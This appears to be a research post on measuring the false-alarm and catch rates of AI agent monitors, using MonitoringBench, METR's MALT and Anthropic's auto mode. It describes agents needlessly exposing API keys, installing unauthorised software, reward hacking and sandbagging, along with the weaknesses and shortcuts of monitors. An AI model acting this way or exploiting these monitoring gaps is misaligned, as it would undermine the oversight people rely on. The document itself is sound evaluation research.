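An agent with no harmful task can still do something a monitor should flag, so Kucukkurt and Elasky had GPT-5.6 Sol score all 550 honest runs, using MonitoringBench's grading prompt and descriptions of the four harmful side tasks from the attacks. They replaced every run that scored 7 or more with a new one that passed the same screening.

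Twelve runs scored that high. In nine of them, across five tasks, the agent read an API key (a password for programs) from the machine's configuration and used it unnecessarily, for example by writing it into its solution or building an unneeded feature that sent it elsewhere. In the other three, the agent installed software from unauthorised addresses.

Kucukkurt and Elasky argue that calling these runs benign would mislabel them and unfairly penalise good monitors. That is a good reason to exclude them if the test measures whether a monitor recognises bad conduct, since flagging a needlessly exposed API key is hardly a mistake. But the screening also removes the honest agents that look most like saboteurs, and a company's real agents will presumably keep behaving this way. At the same rate, 10,000 honest runs would include about 220 such runs, more than twice the hypothetical team's budget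 of 100 audits.

The 12 runs could have made a large difference to Kimi, the best monitor. Kimi has recorded verdicts on 547 of the honest runs and flagged 13, or 2.4%. If the original 12 had stayed and Kimi had flagged them all, its false-alarm rate could have risen to about 4.6%. Its implied $d'$ would have fallen from 3.05 to 2.76, and its queue would have contained about 457 false alarms instead of 240. For GPT-5.6 Luna, which flagged far more honest runs, the rate would have risen only from 31.5% to 33.7%.

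These are upper limits, because Kimi might have passed some of the 12. But if Kimi gave these 12 runs its highest scores, they alone would determine the strict threshold needed for a 1% false-alarm rate.

Screening with Sol also removed the honest runs it rated most suspicious, so Sol would now look unusually good on this set. Other monitors that react to the same things could benefit too. The effect can't be very strong for Luna, since it still flagged 173 of the runs that Sol, its sibling model, had cleared.

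The safe transcripts that Yan and colleagues used for training are a more extreme case, because the monitor had passed all of them. Testing the same monitor on transcripts selected this way would always give a false-alarm rate of zero.

A company can also change what its honest agents do. In the online discussion where monika j argued for including firewall changes in honest test runs, another participant suggested telling the agents never to use a particular firewall command. A monitor could then flag every use of that command without many false alarms. monika j replied that the honest runs should show the model's default behaviour and not be fitted to one kind of attack. Both views are reasonable, but a team should leave firewall commands or API keys out of its test only if its real agents have stopped using them.

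### What counts as benign

The 12 rejected runs were benign by one definition but not by another. Some studies define benign by assignment, meaning nobody gave the agent a harmful task. Others define it by conduct, meaning the agent did nothing wrong. A transcript can also count as benign by review, if a person or model examined it and found no misbehaviour. The table shows how these definitions can give different results.

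| What the agent did | By assignment | By conduct | By review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted its own stale lock file | Benign | Benign | Depends on the reviewer |
| Had only its normal task but exposed an API key | Benign | Not benign | Probably not benign |
| Had a harmful second task but ignored it | Not benign | Benign | Probably benign |
| Underperformed on purpose and left no trace | Depends on its instructions | Not benign | Benign |

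Labels based on an agent's assignment are easy to produce and certain, because the researchers know what they told the agent to do. They work well for testing whether monitors detect agents that carry out harmful instructions. But they count a monitor as wrong when it flags an agent that oversteps on its own initiative. Kucukkurt and Elasky started with assignment labels and then added a review.

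Ben-Levi and colleagues label a transcript by whether the agent pursued a malicious side task, so an agent that received one and ignored it would count as benign. monika j labels by outcome. In her firewall example, a run is an attack if an unauthorised address gained access and honest if none did. Under that rule, an agent that tried to open the firewall and failed would need a separate label.

Whether a flag counts as a false alarm or a catch can depend on how an honest transcript is defined. Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode to block agents that search for credentials the user didn't give them, so stopping one counts as a success. If honesty is defined by the agent's assigned task, flagging the same agent would be a false alarm if it had been given only its normal task. MonitoringBenchHonest no longer includes the nine runs in which agents used API keys needlessly, so they count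 as neither false alarms nor catches.

### METR's reviewed transcripts

METR's MALT dataset is much larger and gives an idea of how many unreviewed labels are wrong. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 benign. The other 1,676 contained behaviour that could distort an evaluation, such as reward hacking, sandbagging or giving up early. METR had prompted the agents to misbehave in 1,505 of these, so the behaviour arose without prompting in only 171.

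METR presumes that the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts are benign, because it neither prompted nor detected any of these behaviours in them. It estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. That would be about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the 171 confirmed unprompted cases.

Errors of this size can make a good monitor look bad. Write $e$ for the share of supposedly benign transcripts that contain misbehaviour, $f$ for the monitor's true false-alarm rate and $t$ for its catch rate on the mislabelled transcripts. Then

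$$\text{measured false-alarm rate} = (1-e)f + et .$$

Kucukkurt and Elasky's worry about wrong labels is well founded. If 6% of the transcripts labelled honest actually contain misbehaviour, a monitor that flags 1% of honest transcripts and catches 80% of misbehaviour would have a measured false-alarm rate of 5.7%. A perfect monitor would have a measured rate of 6%, so it would fail a test that allowed at most 5%.

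METR avoids most of this problem by reporting monitor results only on the reviewed transcripts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. METR chose 5% because that is roughly the share of runs its staff can review during an evaluation.

For its main results on the reviewed set, METR compared runs containing the behaviour it was looking for with entirely benign runs, and left out runs with other labels. When it put those back, false alarms rose, because monitors looking for reward hacking also flagged runs that resembled sandbagging, and vice versa. METR thinks a more specific prompt could reduce the confusion. A team looking for any kind of misbehaviour might want some of these flags, but METR notes that an agent's behaviour can also fit its labels for innocent reasons.

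The benign and misbehaving runs also come largely from different models. Of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs, 988 come from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while all 1,505 prompted runs come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A monitor that could recognise the model would separate these groups almost perfectly.

A monitor could use an even simpler shortcut on the reward-hacking runs. METR's breakdown lists 98 of them, and 53 lack the agent's written reasoning, compared with 2 of the reviewed benign runs. A program that flagged every transcript without reasoning would catch 54% of the reward hacking at a false-alarm rate of 0.2%.

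METR's monitors probably didn't benefit much from these shortcuts. They had general prompts and no training on the dataset, and telling them which model the agent was didn't change how well they detected sandbagging. A monitor fine-tuned on MALT would be more likely to exploit the shortcuts. The unreviewed part of the dataset includes 1,801 presumably benign runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and reviewing some of those would provide a fairer comparison for the prompted runs.

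METR did remove one obvious clue to which agents were misbehaving. Agents it had told to misbehave often mentioned the instruction in their reasoning, so METR had Claude Sonnet 4 edit out these mentions. It put the reasoning from all runs through the same process, so that traces of editing wouldn't identify the misbehaving ones.

### Real traffic

Records of a company's own agents at work contain the unusual requests, failed commands and clumsy repairs that a benchmark may lack, but usually nobody has labelled them. For example, Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate for auto mode apparently counts all 40 blocks among 10,000 staff actions as false alarms. If one action in a thousand was overeager and the classifier caught 83% of those, about eight of the 40 blocks would have been correct.

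Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks designed to be difficult for it. According to BestHub's summary of the paper, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the team wrote 128 versions of four routine tasks, such as cleaning up old branches or restarting a service, varying how specific the request was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Of the 111 actions the judges considered acceptable, auto mode blocked 22, or 19.8%.

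The 19.8% block rate is about 50 times Anthropic's rate of 0.4%. The small sample explains little of the gap, because the 95% interval for the 19.8% is roughly 13% to 28% if the actions are independent. Claude Opus labeled the actions, with some human checks, so a few of the 22 blocks may have been justified. But most of the difference probably comes from which honest actions were tested. If 19.8% of equally ambiguous actions by Anthropic's staff were blocked, about 200 such actions would account for all 40 blocks, so they could make up at most about 2% of the 10,000.

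The false-alarm rate also depends on which actions a study counts. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026) is a set of 4,000 real actions from Claude Code sessions in which users had switched off permission requests. Only 2,110 of them would reach the reviewing model, because auto mode's fixed rules allow the rest, including all file reads. If the reviewing model wrongly blocked 40, the rate would be 1.0% of all actions or 1.9% of those it reviewed. Similarly, BestHub reports that the rate in Ji and colleagues' test rises from 19.8% to 31.9% when only the actions that reached the classifier are counted.

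Real actions aren't automatically representative either. *SWE-BENIGN* draws its sample from a pool in which five users account for 51% of the actions. It also leaves out the longest 2% of transcripts so that every monitor can process the rest. In an earlier measurement, a monitor had blocked 2.2% of the actions that this limit excludes and 1.2% of those it keeps, so the limit slightly favours the monitor. Markers replace passwords and keys in the source data, and some monitors reasoned about these markers. Although the dataset's name suggests that its actions are benign, they have no labels for harm. The documentation recommends using the set to compare monitors and warns against treating a rate measured on it as a monitor's false-alarm rate in real use.

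A team can estimate the false-alarm rate on its own traffic without labelling every transcript. When misbehaviour is rare, almost all transcripts are benign, so the team only needs to check the flagged ones and divide the number of false alarms by the total number of transcripts. For Anthropic's test, this would mean checking 40 actions instead of 10,000. The estimate depends on reviewers judging the flags correctly, and Redwood Research's auditors often couldn't tell sabotage from honest research.

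Checking only flagged transcripts can't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how much misbehaviour is in the transcripts that passed. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* describes a similar problem in medicine. In routine care, doctors decide who gets the definitive test partly from earlier results, so patients with reassuring results may never have their diagnosis checked. Anthropic's set of 52 real overeager actions has the same weakness. It includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. The classifier's 83% catch rate may therefore overstate how often it catches less obvious cases.

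According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitors miss on varied real traffic, and that doing so would take more targeted tests. For now, a team needs constructed attacks to measure how many a monitor catches, and its own traffic to predict how many false alarms its auditors will face. A matched set like MonitoringBenchHonest is more useful for choosing between monitors, because they are all run on the same transcripts and have fewer irrelevant differences between transcripts to rely on.

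## How should an evaluation report catches and false alarms?

In an invented example, a team's monitor catches 40% of sabotage at a 1% false-alarm rate. The team gives the monitor a new prompt, keeps the same threshold and repeats the test, and the monitor now catches 70%. If the agents completed their sabotage in every run, undetected sabotage has fallen from 60% to 30%, and the team could truthfully report that it had halved.

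But the false-alarm rate has risen from 1% to 6%. When the team raises the threshold until the monitor again flags only 1% of benign transcripts, the new prompt catches 45% of the sabotage.

### Splitting the gain

Write $C_{\text{old}}(f)$ and $C_{\text{new}}(f)$ for the catch rates of the two prompts at a false-alarm rate of $f$. The reported gain of 30 points then has two parts:

$$\underbrace{C_{\text{new}}(6\%) - C_{\text{old}}(1\%)}_{30\text{ points}} = \underbrace{C_{\text{new}}(1\%) - C_{\text{old}}(1\%)}_{5\text{ points}} + \underbrace{C_{\text{new}}(6\%) - C_{\text{new}}(1\%)}_{25\text{ points}} .$$

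Better separation accounts for 5 of the 30 extra points in the catch rate, and the other 25 come from accepting more false alarms. In a batch of 10,000 transcripts with 100 sabotaged ones, the new prompt at its original threshold makes 30 more catches and raises 495 more false alarms. Checking those false alarms takes about 124 hours at 15 minutes each. At the stricter threshold, the new prompt makes 5 more catches and raises no extra false alarms.

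The split between better detection and extra false alarms depends on the false-alarm rate at which the team compares the prompts. The old prompt's operating point implies a $d'$ of about 2.07, so under the bell-curve model it would also catch 70% if the team lowered its threshold to allow 6% false alarms. At that rate, the new prompt is no improvement, and all 30 points come from allowing more false alarms. A team that can audit only 1% of honest work still gains 5 points from the new prompt. Both splits are correct, so a report has to state the rate it used.

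*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports a case where the catch rate rose with almost no overall gain. Monitors read a model's written reasoning and judged whether a nudge had changed its behaviour. In one setting, their detection rate was 11 points higher when the nudge was explicit than when it was implicit, but a score that also counts false alarms rose only from 0.486 to 0.496. In two other settings, the detection rate rose by 46 and 42 points and the score by 0.33 and 0.34, so those gains were mostly real. In the first setting, the benign cases were also harder when the nudge was explicit, so the monitors may not have become more suspicious.

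### What each measure leaves out

That combined score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) calculates it as the catch rate multiplied by the share of benign cases that the monitor does not flag. The table gives this and other common measures for the invented example. The last two columns use the same prompt and scores and differ only in the threshold.

| Measure | Old prompt, 1% false alarms | New prompt, 6% | New prompt, 1% |
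|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 40% | 70% | 45% |
| Accuracy on balanced data | 69.5% | 82% | 72% |
| g-mean² | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| F1 on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| F1 at 1% prevalence | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Precision at 1% prevalence | 29% | 11% | 31% |

When half the transcripts in a dataset contain sabotage, accuracy weights one percentage point of catch rate the same as one point of false-alarm rate. In a real batch of 10,000 transcripts where 1% contain sabotage, one point of catch rate is one sabotage transcript, while one point of false-alarm rate is 99 honest ones. Under the bell-curve model, balanced accuracy and g-mean² are both highest when the threshold is halfway between the average benign score and the average misbehaving score. With the old prompt, that threshold would flag 15% of honest work.

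F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate. It ranks the new prompt at 6% false alarms first on balanced data but last at 1% prevalence. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* avoids F1 because misuse is much more common in a benchmark than in real use.

Precision at a stated prevalence describes an auditor's workload well, but it ignores misses. If a monitor flags only one transcript out of 10,000, and that transcript contains sabotage, its precision is 100%. Usually nobody knows the prevalence, either. If 0.1% of transcripts contain sabotage instead of 1%, the new prompt's precision at the stricter threshold drops from 31% to about 4%. To account for this, a report can give precision at two or three prevalences.

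An AUROC needs neither a threshold nor a prevalence, which makes it convenient for comparing studies, but it can miss changes in the catch rate at the false-alarm rates that matter. When Ben-Levi and colleagues removed different parts of their hints, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC stayed between 0.67 and 0.69, while its catch rate at 5% false alarms ranged from 18% to 30%. Some of the spread in catch rates is probably chance, because the test was small, but readers could not have told from the AUROC which version caught the most at that false-alarm rate.

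A partial AUROC covers only the useful end of the ROC curve. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov report it for false-alarm rates up to 3%, 5% and 10%. If $x$ is the upper limit, the usual calculation is

$$\text{pAUROC}_x = \frac{1}{x}\int_0^x C(f)\,df ,$$

which is the average catch rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to $x$. For a monitor with a $d'$ of 2 and a limit of 5%, it is about 0.48, between the catch rates of 37% at 1% and 64% at 5%. Because it is an average, a monitor that does badly at 1% and well at 5% can tie with one that does moderately well throughout. Some software also rescales the result so that chance is 0.5, which would turn the same 0.48 into 0.73. A report should therefore say which version it uses.

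The catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the best headline figure, because a team with limited reviewers needs to know how much a monitor catches at the number of false alarms they can review. But it is only one point on the curve of catch rate against false-alarm rate, and when the false-alarm rate is low, a few benign transcripts can change the measured catch rate a lot.

### Thresholds from separate benign runs

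If researchers choose a false-alarm rate and set the threshold to match it on a set of honest runs, measuring false alarms on those same runs will just return the rate they chose. To learn whether the rate holds on other honest runs, they need to measure it on runs that weren't used to set the threshold.

*SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which detects groups of agents that jointly probe a network, gives a simple rule. Take $n$ separate benign scores, sort them from lowest to highest, and use the score at position

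$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold for a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$. With 299 benign streams of traffic and an $\alpha$ of 1%, $k$ is 297, so the threshold is the third-highest score. If a new benign stream comes from the same source, it is equally likely to land in any of the 300 possible places in the ranking. The chance that it lands above the threshold is then 3 in 300, or 1%. Each stream's score is its maximum over the whole stream, so the 1% applies to complete streams and not to single checks. The rule needs at least 99 benign scores for a 1% rate and 999 for 0.1%.

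The 1% is an average over many possible sets of benign runs, and a single threshold can miss the target by a lot. With 120 benign runs and a target of 5%, the rule picks the sixth-highest score. That threshold's true false-alarm rate falls between about 2% and 9% in 95% of cases. For a monitor with a $d'$ of 2, this variation alone can move the catch rate anywhere from 47% to 75%.

Differences between benign runs can affect the false-alarm rate more than chance does. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that compares texts for similarity. Its threshold produced no alarms on 192 benign replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. On new benign requests in new formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 replies from Luna (8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (36%). Compared with a looser threshold, it also cut the guardrail's catches among Luna's replies from 11 of 19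 to 1 of 19. The requests and formats changed together, so the experiment can't show which caused the extra alarms.

Choosing the threshold on the test runs can also inflate results when the best threshold is hard to guess in advance. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* counts how often a monitor's first flag comes after an agent commits to something harmful and before it finishes. A stricter threshold can improve this figure by removing flags that came too early. In one of the paper's two tests, choosing the threshold on the test runs inflated the figure by about 12 points on average. The ordinary catch rate hardly changed, because it is always highest at the lowest threshold within the limit.

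A threshold taken from test data has one good use, which is comparing detectors at the same number of false alarms. *NormDetect* (2026) does this with a new and an older detector of machine-written text. The older one flagged 21 of 7,521 human documents, 2.8 times as many as its threshold should have allowed, so the researchers moved the new detector's threshold until it flagged 21 as well. The new detector then caught 61.2% of machine-written texts and the older one 60.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers present this as a diagnostic and don't claim that either detector would perform that way in use.

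### When many scores tie

Even with plenty of benign runs, a monitor may be unable to match the chosen false-alarm rate. In the misuse benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each of the agent's messages from 1 to 10 in whole numbers, and the highest score in a run determined whether to flag it. With one prompt, a threshold of 9 flagged 14.5% of benign runs and a threshold of 10 flagged none. The study's limit was 10%, so Haiku's catch rate of 55% was measured at a false-alarm rate of 0%.

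Qwen3.5 4B, a much smaller model, had almost the same AUROC with that prompt (0.942 versus Haiku's 0.946) but caught 90%. Its scores were averages of five answers, which gave it many more possible thresholds. A reader who saw only "catch rate at 10% false alarms" would think Haiku was far worse, although the two monitors had different false alarm rates. Haiku also ran on only a quarter of the transcripts.

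Averaging several answers helps but doesn't always solve the problem. Gemma 4's scores were also averages of five answers, yet at a limit of 2%, five of its six main combinations of prompt and test had no usable threshold. A team could reach an exact rate by choosing at random among tied transcripts. For Haiku, this would mean flagging every run that scored 10 and about 69% of those that scored 9. A team that doesn't intend to do this in practice should report only rates that a real threshold can produce. *CrisisFake* (2026), another study of machine-written text, follows this rule and marks a threshold as undefined when none meets the limit. The misuse benchmark instead gives the lowest rate the monitor can reach.

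Reporting the number of different scores a monitor produces also helps, because a sudden drop can reveal a fault. When Qwen3.6 27B ran with its default settings, it used up its allowed output on reasoning before it gave a score. The software recorded the lowest score whenever this happened. The AUROC for one prompt fell from 0.967 to 0.500, and the number of different scores fell from 303 to 10.

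An evaluation should also state how it handles missing scores, since each choice favours different monitors. *Telling FIBS* treats a monitor's refusal as the highest suspicion score and leaves out steps with no score for any other reason. The misuse benchmark gives the lowest score to an answer that runs out of space. In Kucukkurt and Elasky's test, Kimi K3 has no recorded verdict on three of the 550 benign runs. If those three counted as flags, its false-alarm rate would be 2.9% instead of 2.4%.

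### How many benign runs are enough?

If a monitor's true false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance that it raises no alarm in $n$ independent benign runs is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

A monitor that raises no false alarms in 550 runs could therefore still have a false alarm rate as high as about 0.5%. By the same formula, showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires the 3,000 clean runs mentioned earlier. *MEMSAD* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memories, gives a range of 0 to 0.4% for no false alarms in 1,000 cases, while this formula gives an upper limit of 0.3%. The paper's limit is higher because its 95% interval is two-sided and leaves only 2.5% at the upper end.

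A team should plan for more than 3,000 runs, since a single alarm raises the requirement to about 4,700. Even a monitor with a true rate of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, would have only a 22% chance of raising no alarms in 3,000 runs.

When there are some false alarms, the Wilson interval, a standard method, gives a plausible range for the false alarm rate. Kimi's 13 false alarms in 547 runs are compatible with rates from about 1.4% to 4.0%. At those rates, Kimi's 240 false alarms in the earlier queue of 10,000 transcripts, 10 of them sabotaged, could have been from about 140 to 400.

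These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but Kucukkurt and Elasky's 550 benign runs cover only 116 tasks. If a task requires an odd-looking step, the monitor may flag several runs of it for the same reason. With an average of $m$ runs per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between the verdicts on runs of the same task, the number of runs is worth only about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} .$$

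For Kimi, $m$ is about 4.7. A correlation of 0.2 makes 547 runs equivalent to about 314 independent ones and widens the interval to between 1.2% and 4.7%. If all runs of a task got the same verdict, there would be only 116 independent observations and the interval would be 0.8% to 7.0%. In that case, finding no false alarms in 550 runs would still be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.5%. Running new tasks is therefore more useful than rerunning old ones.

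An evaluation should report intervals for catch rates as well. With 550 attacks per prompt and fixed thresholds, the difference between 40% and 45% has a margin of error of almost 6 points, so the team in the invented example couldn't be sure of any improvement. Running both prompts on the same attacks usually narrows this margin, because the two prompts tend to miss the same attacks.

Uncertainty about the threshold adds to the margin of error. A bootstrap can include it by drawing many random samples from the original runs, with repeats, and setting the threshold again in each sample. In the misuse benchmark, the simplest Gemma monitor caught 78% of one kind of attack, but in 12% of the bootstrap samples no threshold stayed within the 10% limit. The researchers counted the catch rate in those samples as zero, so the lower end of the interval was zero. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does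 Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) samples whole questions before it samples answers, to account for repeated items. The same approach would work for agents' tasks.

### What studies report now

METR's monitorability evaluation of January 2026 sets its 5% threshold separately for each pairing of agent and monitor. METR chose 5% for statistical reasons, because it is fairly low but doesn't require a very large number of benign runs. The 5% in METR's MALT dataset instead reflected how many runs METR's staff could review.

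Separate thresholds make the comparison between monitors fair, because a monitor gets no advantage from rating a particular agent's style as more suspicious. But a company that used one threshold for all its agents would get a different false-alarm rate for each. METR's thresholds are also uncertain. When METR kept the threshold fixed in its bootstrap, the intervals were at most about 10 points wide. When it recalculated the threshold for each sample, some were about 50 points wide. METR notes that even these intervals don't fully account for its choice of side tasks. The choice of main tasks adds uncertainty too, since 120 benign runs on six tasks amount to about 25 independent ones if the correlation between runs on the same task is 0.2.

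The table compares METR's practice with that of four other studies.

| Study | Measures | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Share of runs with a completed, unflagged side task | 5% for each agent and monitor |
| Ben-Levi and colleagues | AUROC and catch rate | 5%, from 620 benign runs |
| Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov | AUROC, partial AUROC and catch rates | 1%, 3% and 5% |
| Kucukkurt and Elasky | Catch rate, false-alarm rate, accuracy and raw counts | Different for each monitor |
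| *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* | AUROC, catch rate and timing of the first flag | At most 10% |

None of these rates is wrong, but catch rates from different rows can't be compared. Readers can calculate intervals and precision from Kucukkurt and Elasky's raw counts, but they would need the individual scores to compare the monitors at the same false-alarm rate.

Medical researchers have a common standard for this kind of report, STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies), a checklist whose 2015 version has 30 items. Researchers who follow it say how they chose participants and the test's threshold, and whether they set the threshold before or after seeing the results. They explain how they handled missing and inconclusive results, show the full table of test results against true diagnoses, and give intervals for their estimates. They also state whether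 the people who made the diagnoses knew the test results.

Most of this applies directly to monitors. In the invented example, a reader would learn that the 6% false-alarm rate resulted from keeping the old threshold and was not chosen deliberately. Hiding the monitor's score from the people who label transcripts also matters, because a high score could persuade them that an honest agent had misbehaved, and they would then count the false alarm as a catch.

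### Bulk screening and human review

One objection to a fixed false-alarm rate is that different jobs need different rates. Kucukkurt and Elasky intend their benign runs for testing costly monitoring, and say that many more false alarms are acceptable in cheap bulk monitoring. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest using weak monitors with hints as an early layer, where a higher false-alarm rate is acceptable.

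The objection is right about the rate, but it doesn't justify comparing two monitors at different rates for the same job. A team can calculate the rate from its review capacity. If people can audit 100 of 10,000 transcripts, the limit is about 1%. If the monitor passes its flags to an AI reviewer that can read 1,000, the limit is about 10%. The team should choose the rate before the test and use it for both the old and new monitors. When monitors work in series, the team should also report the false-alarm rate of the whole system, because that determines how many honest transcripts reach a person.

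An evaluation should limit the share of benign transcripts that a monitor flags, not the share of all transcripts. The two limits are nearly the same in real use, where almost every transcript is benign, but not in a test with many attacks. If half of 2,000 test transcripts contain attacks and a monitor may flag only 2% of the total, it can flag 40, so even a perfect monitor would catch only 4% of the attacks.

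A short table can hold most of what a reader needs. The table below continues the invented example with 1,000 sabotaged and 3,000 benign test runs, each on a different task. The thresholds come from another 1,000 benign runs, and the brackets contain 95% intervals. The strict threshold is for human review, and the loose one is for screening. A real report would also define "benign" and describe how the team chose the honest runs.

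| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, strict threshold | 40% (37–43%) | 45% (42–48%) |
| False alarms, strict threshold | 30 of 3,000, 1.0% (0.7–1.4%) | 30 of 3,000, 1.0% (0.7–1.4%) |
| Catch rate, loose threshold | 70% (67–73%) | 70% (67–73%) |
| False alarms, loose threshold | 180 of 3,000, 6.0% (5.2–6.9%) | 180 of 3,000, 6.0% (5.2–6.9%) |
| Gain at 1% false alarms, threshold set again in each bootstrap sample | | 5 points (−1 to 11) |
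| Precision at 1% prevalence, strict threshold | 29% | 31% |
| Precision at 0.1% prevalence, strict threshold | 4% | 4% |
| Lowest false-alarm rate above zero that a threshold can give | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Runs without a score, counted as flagged | 4 | 6 |
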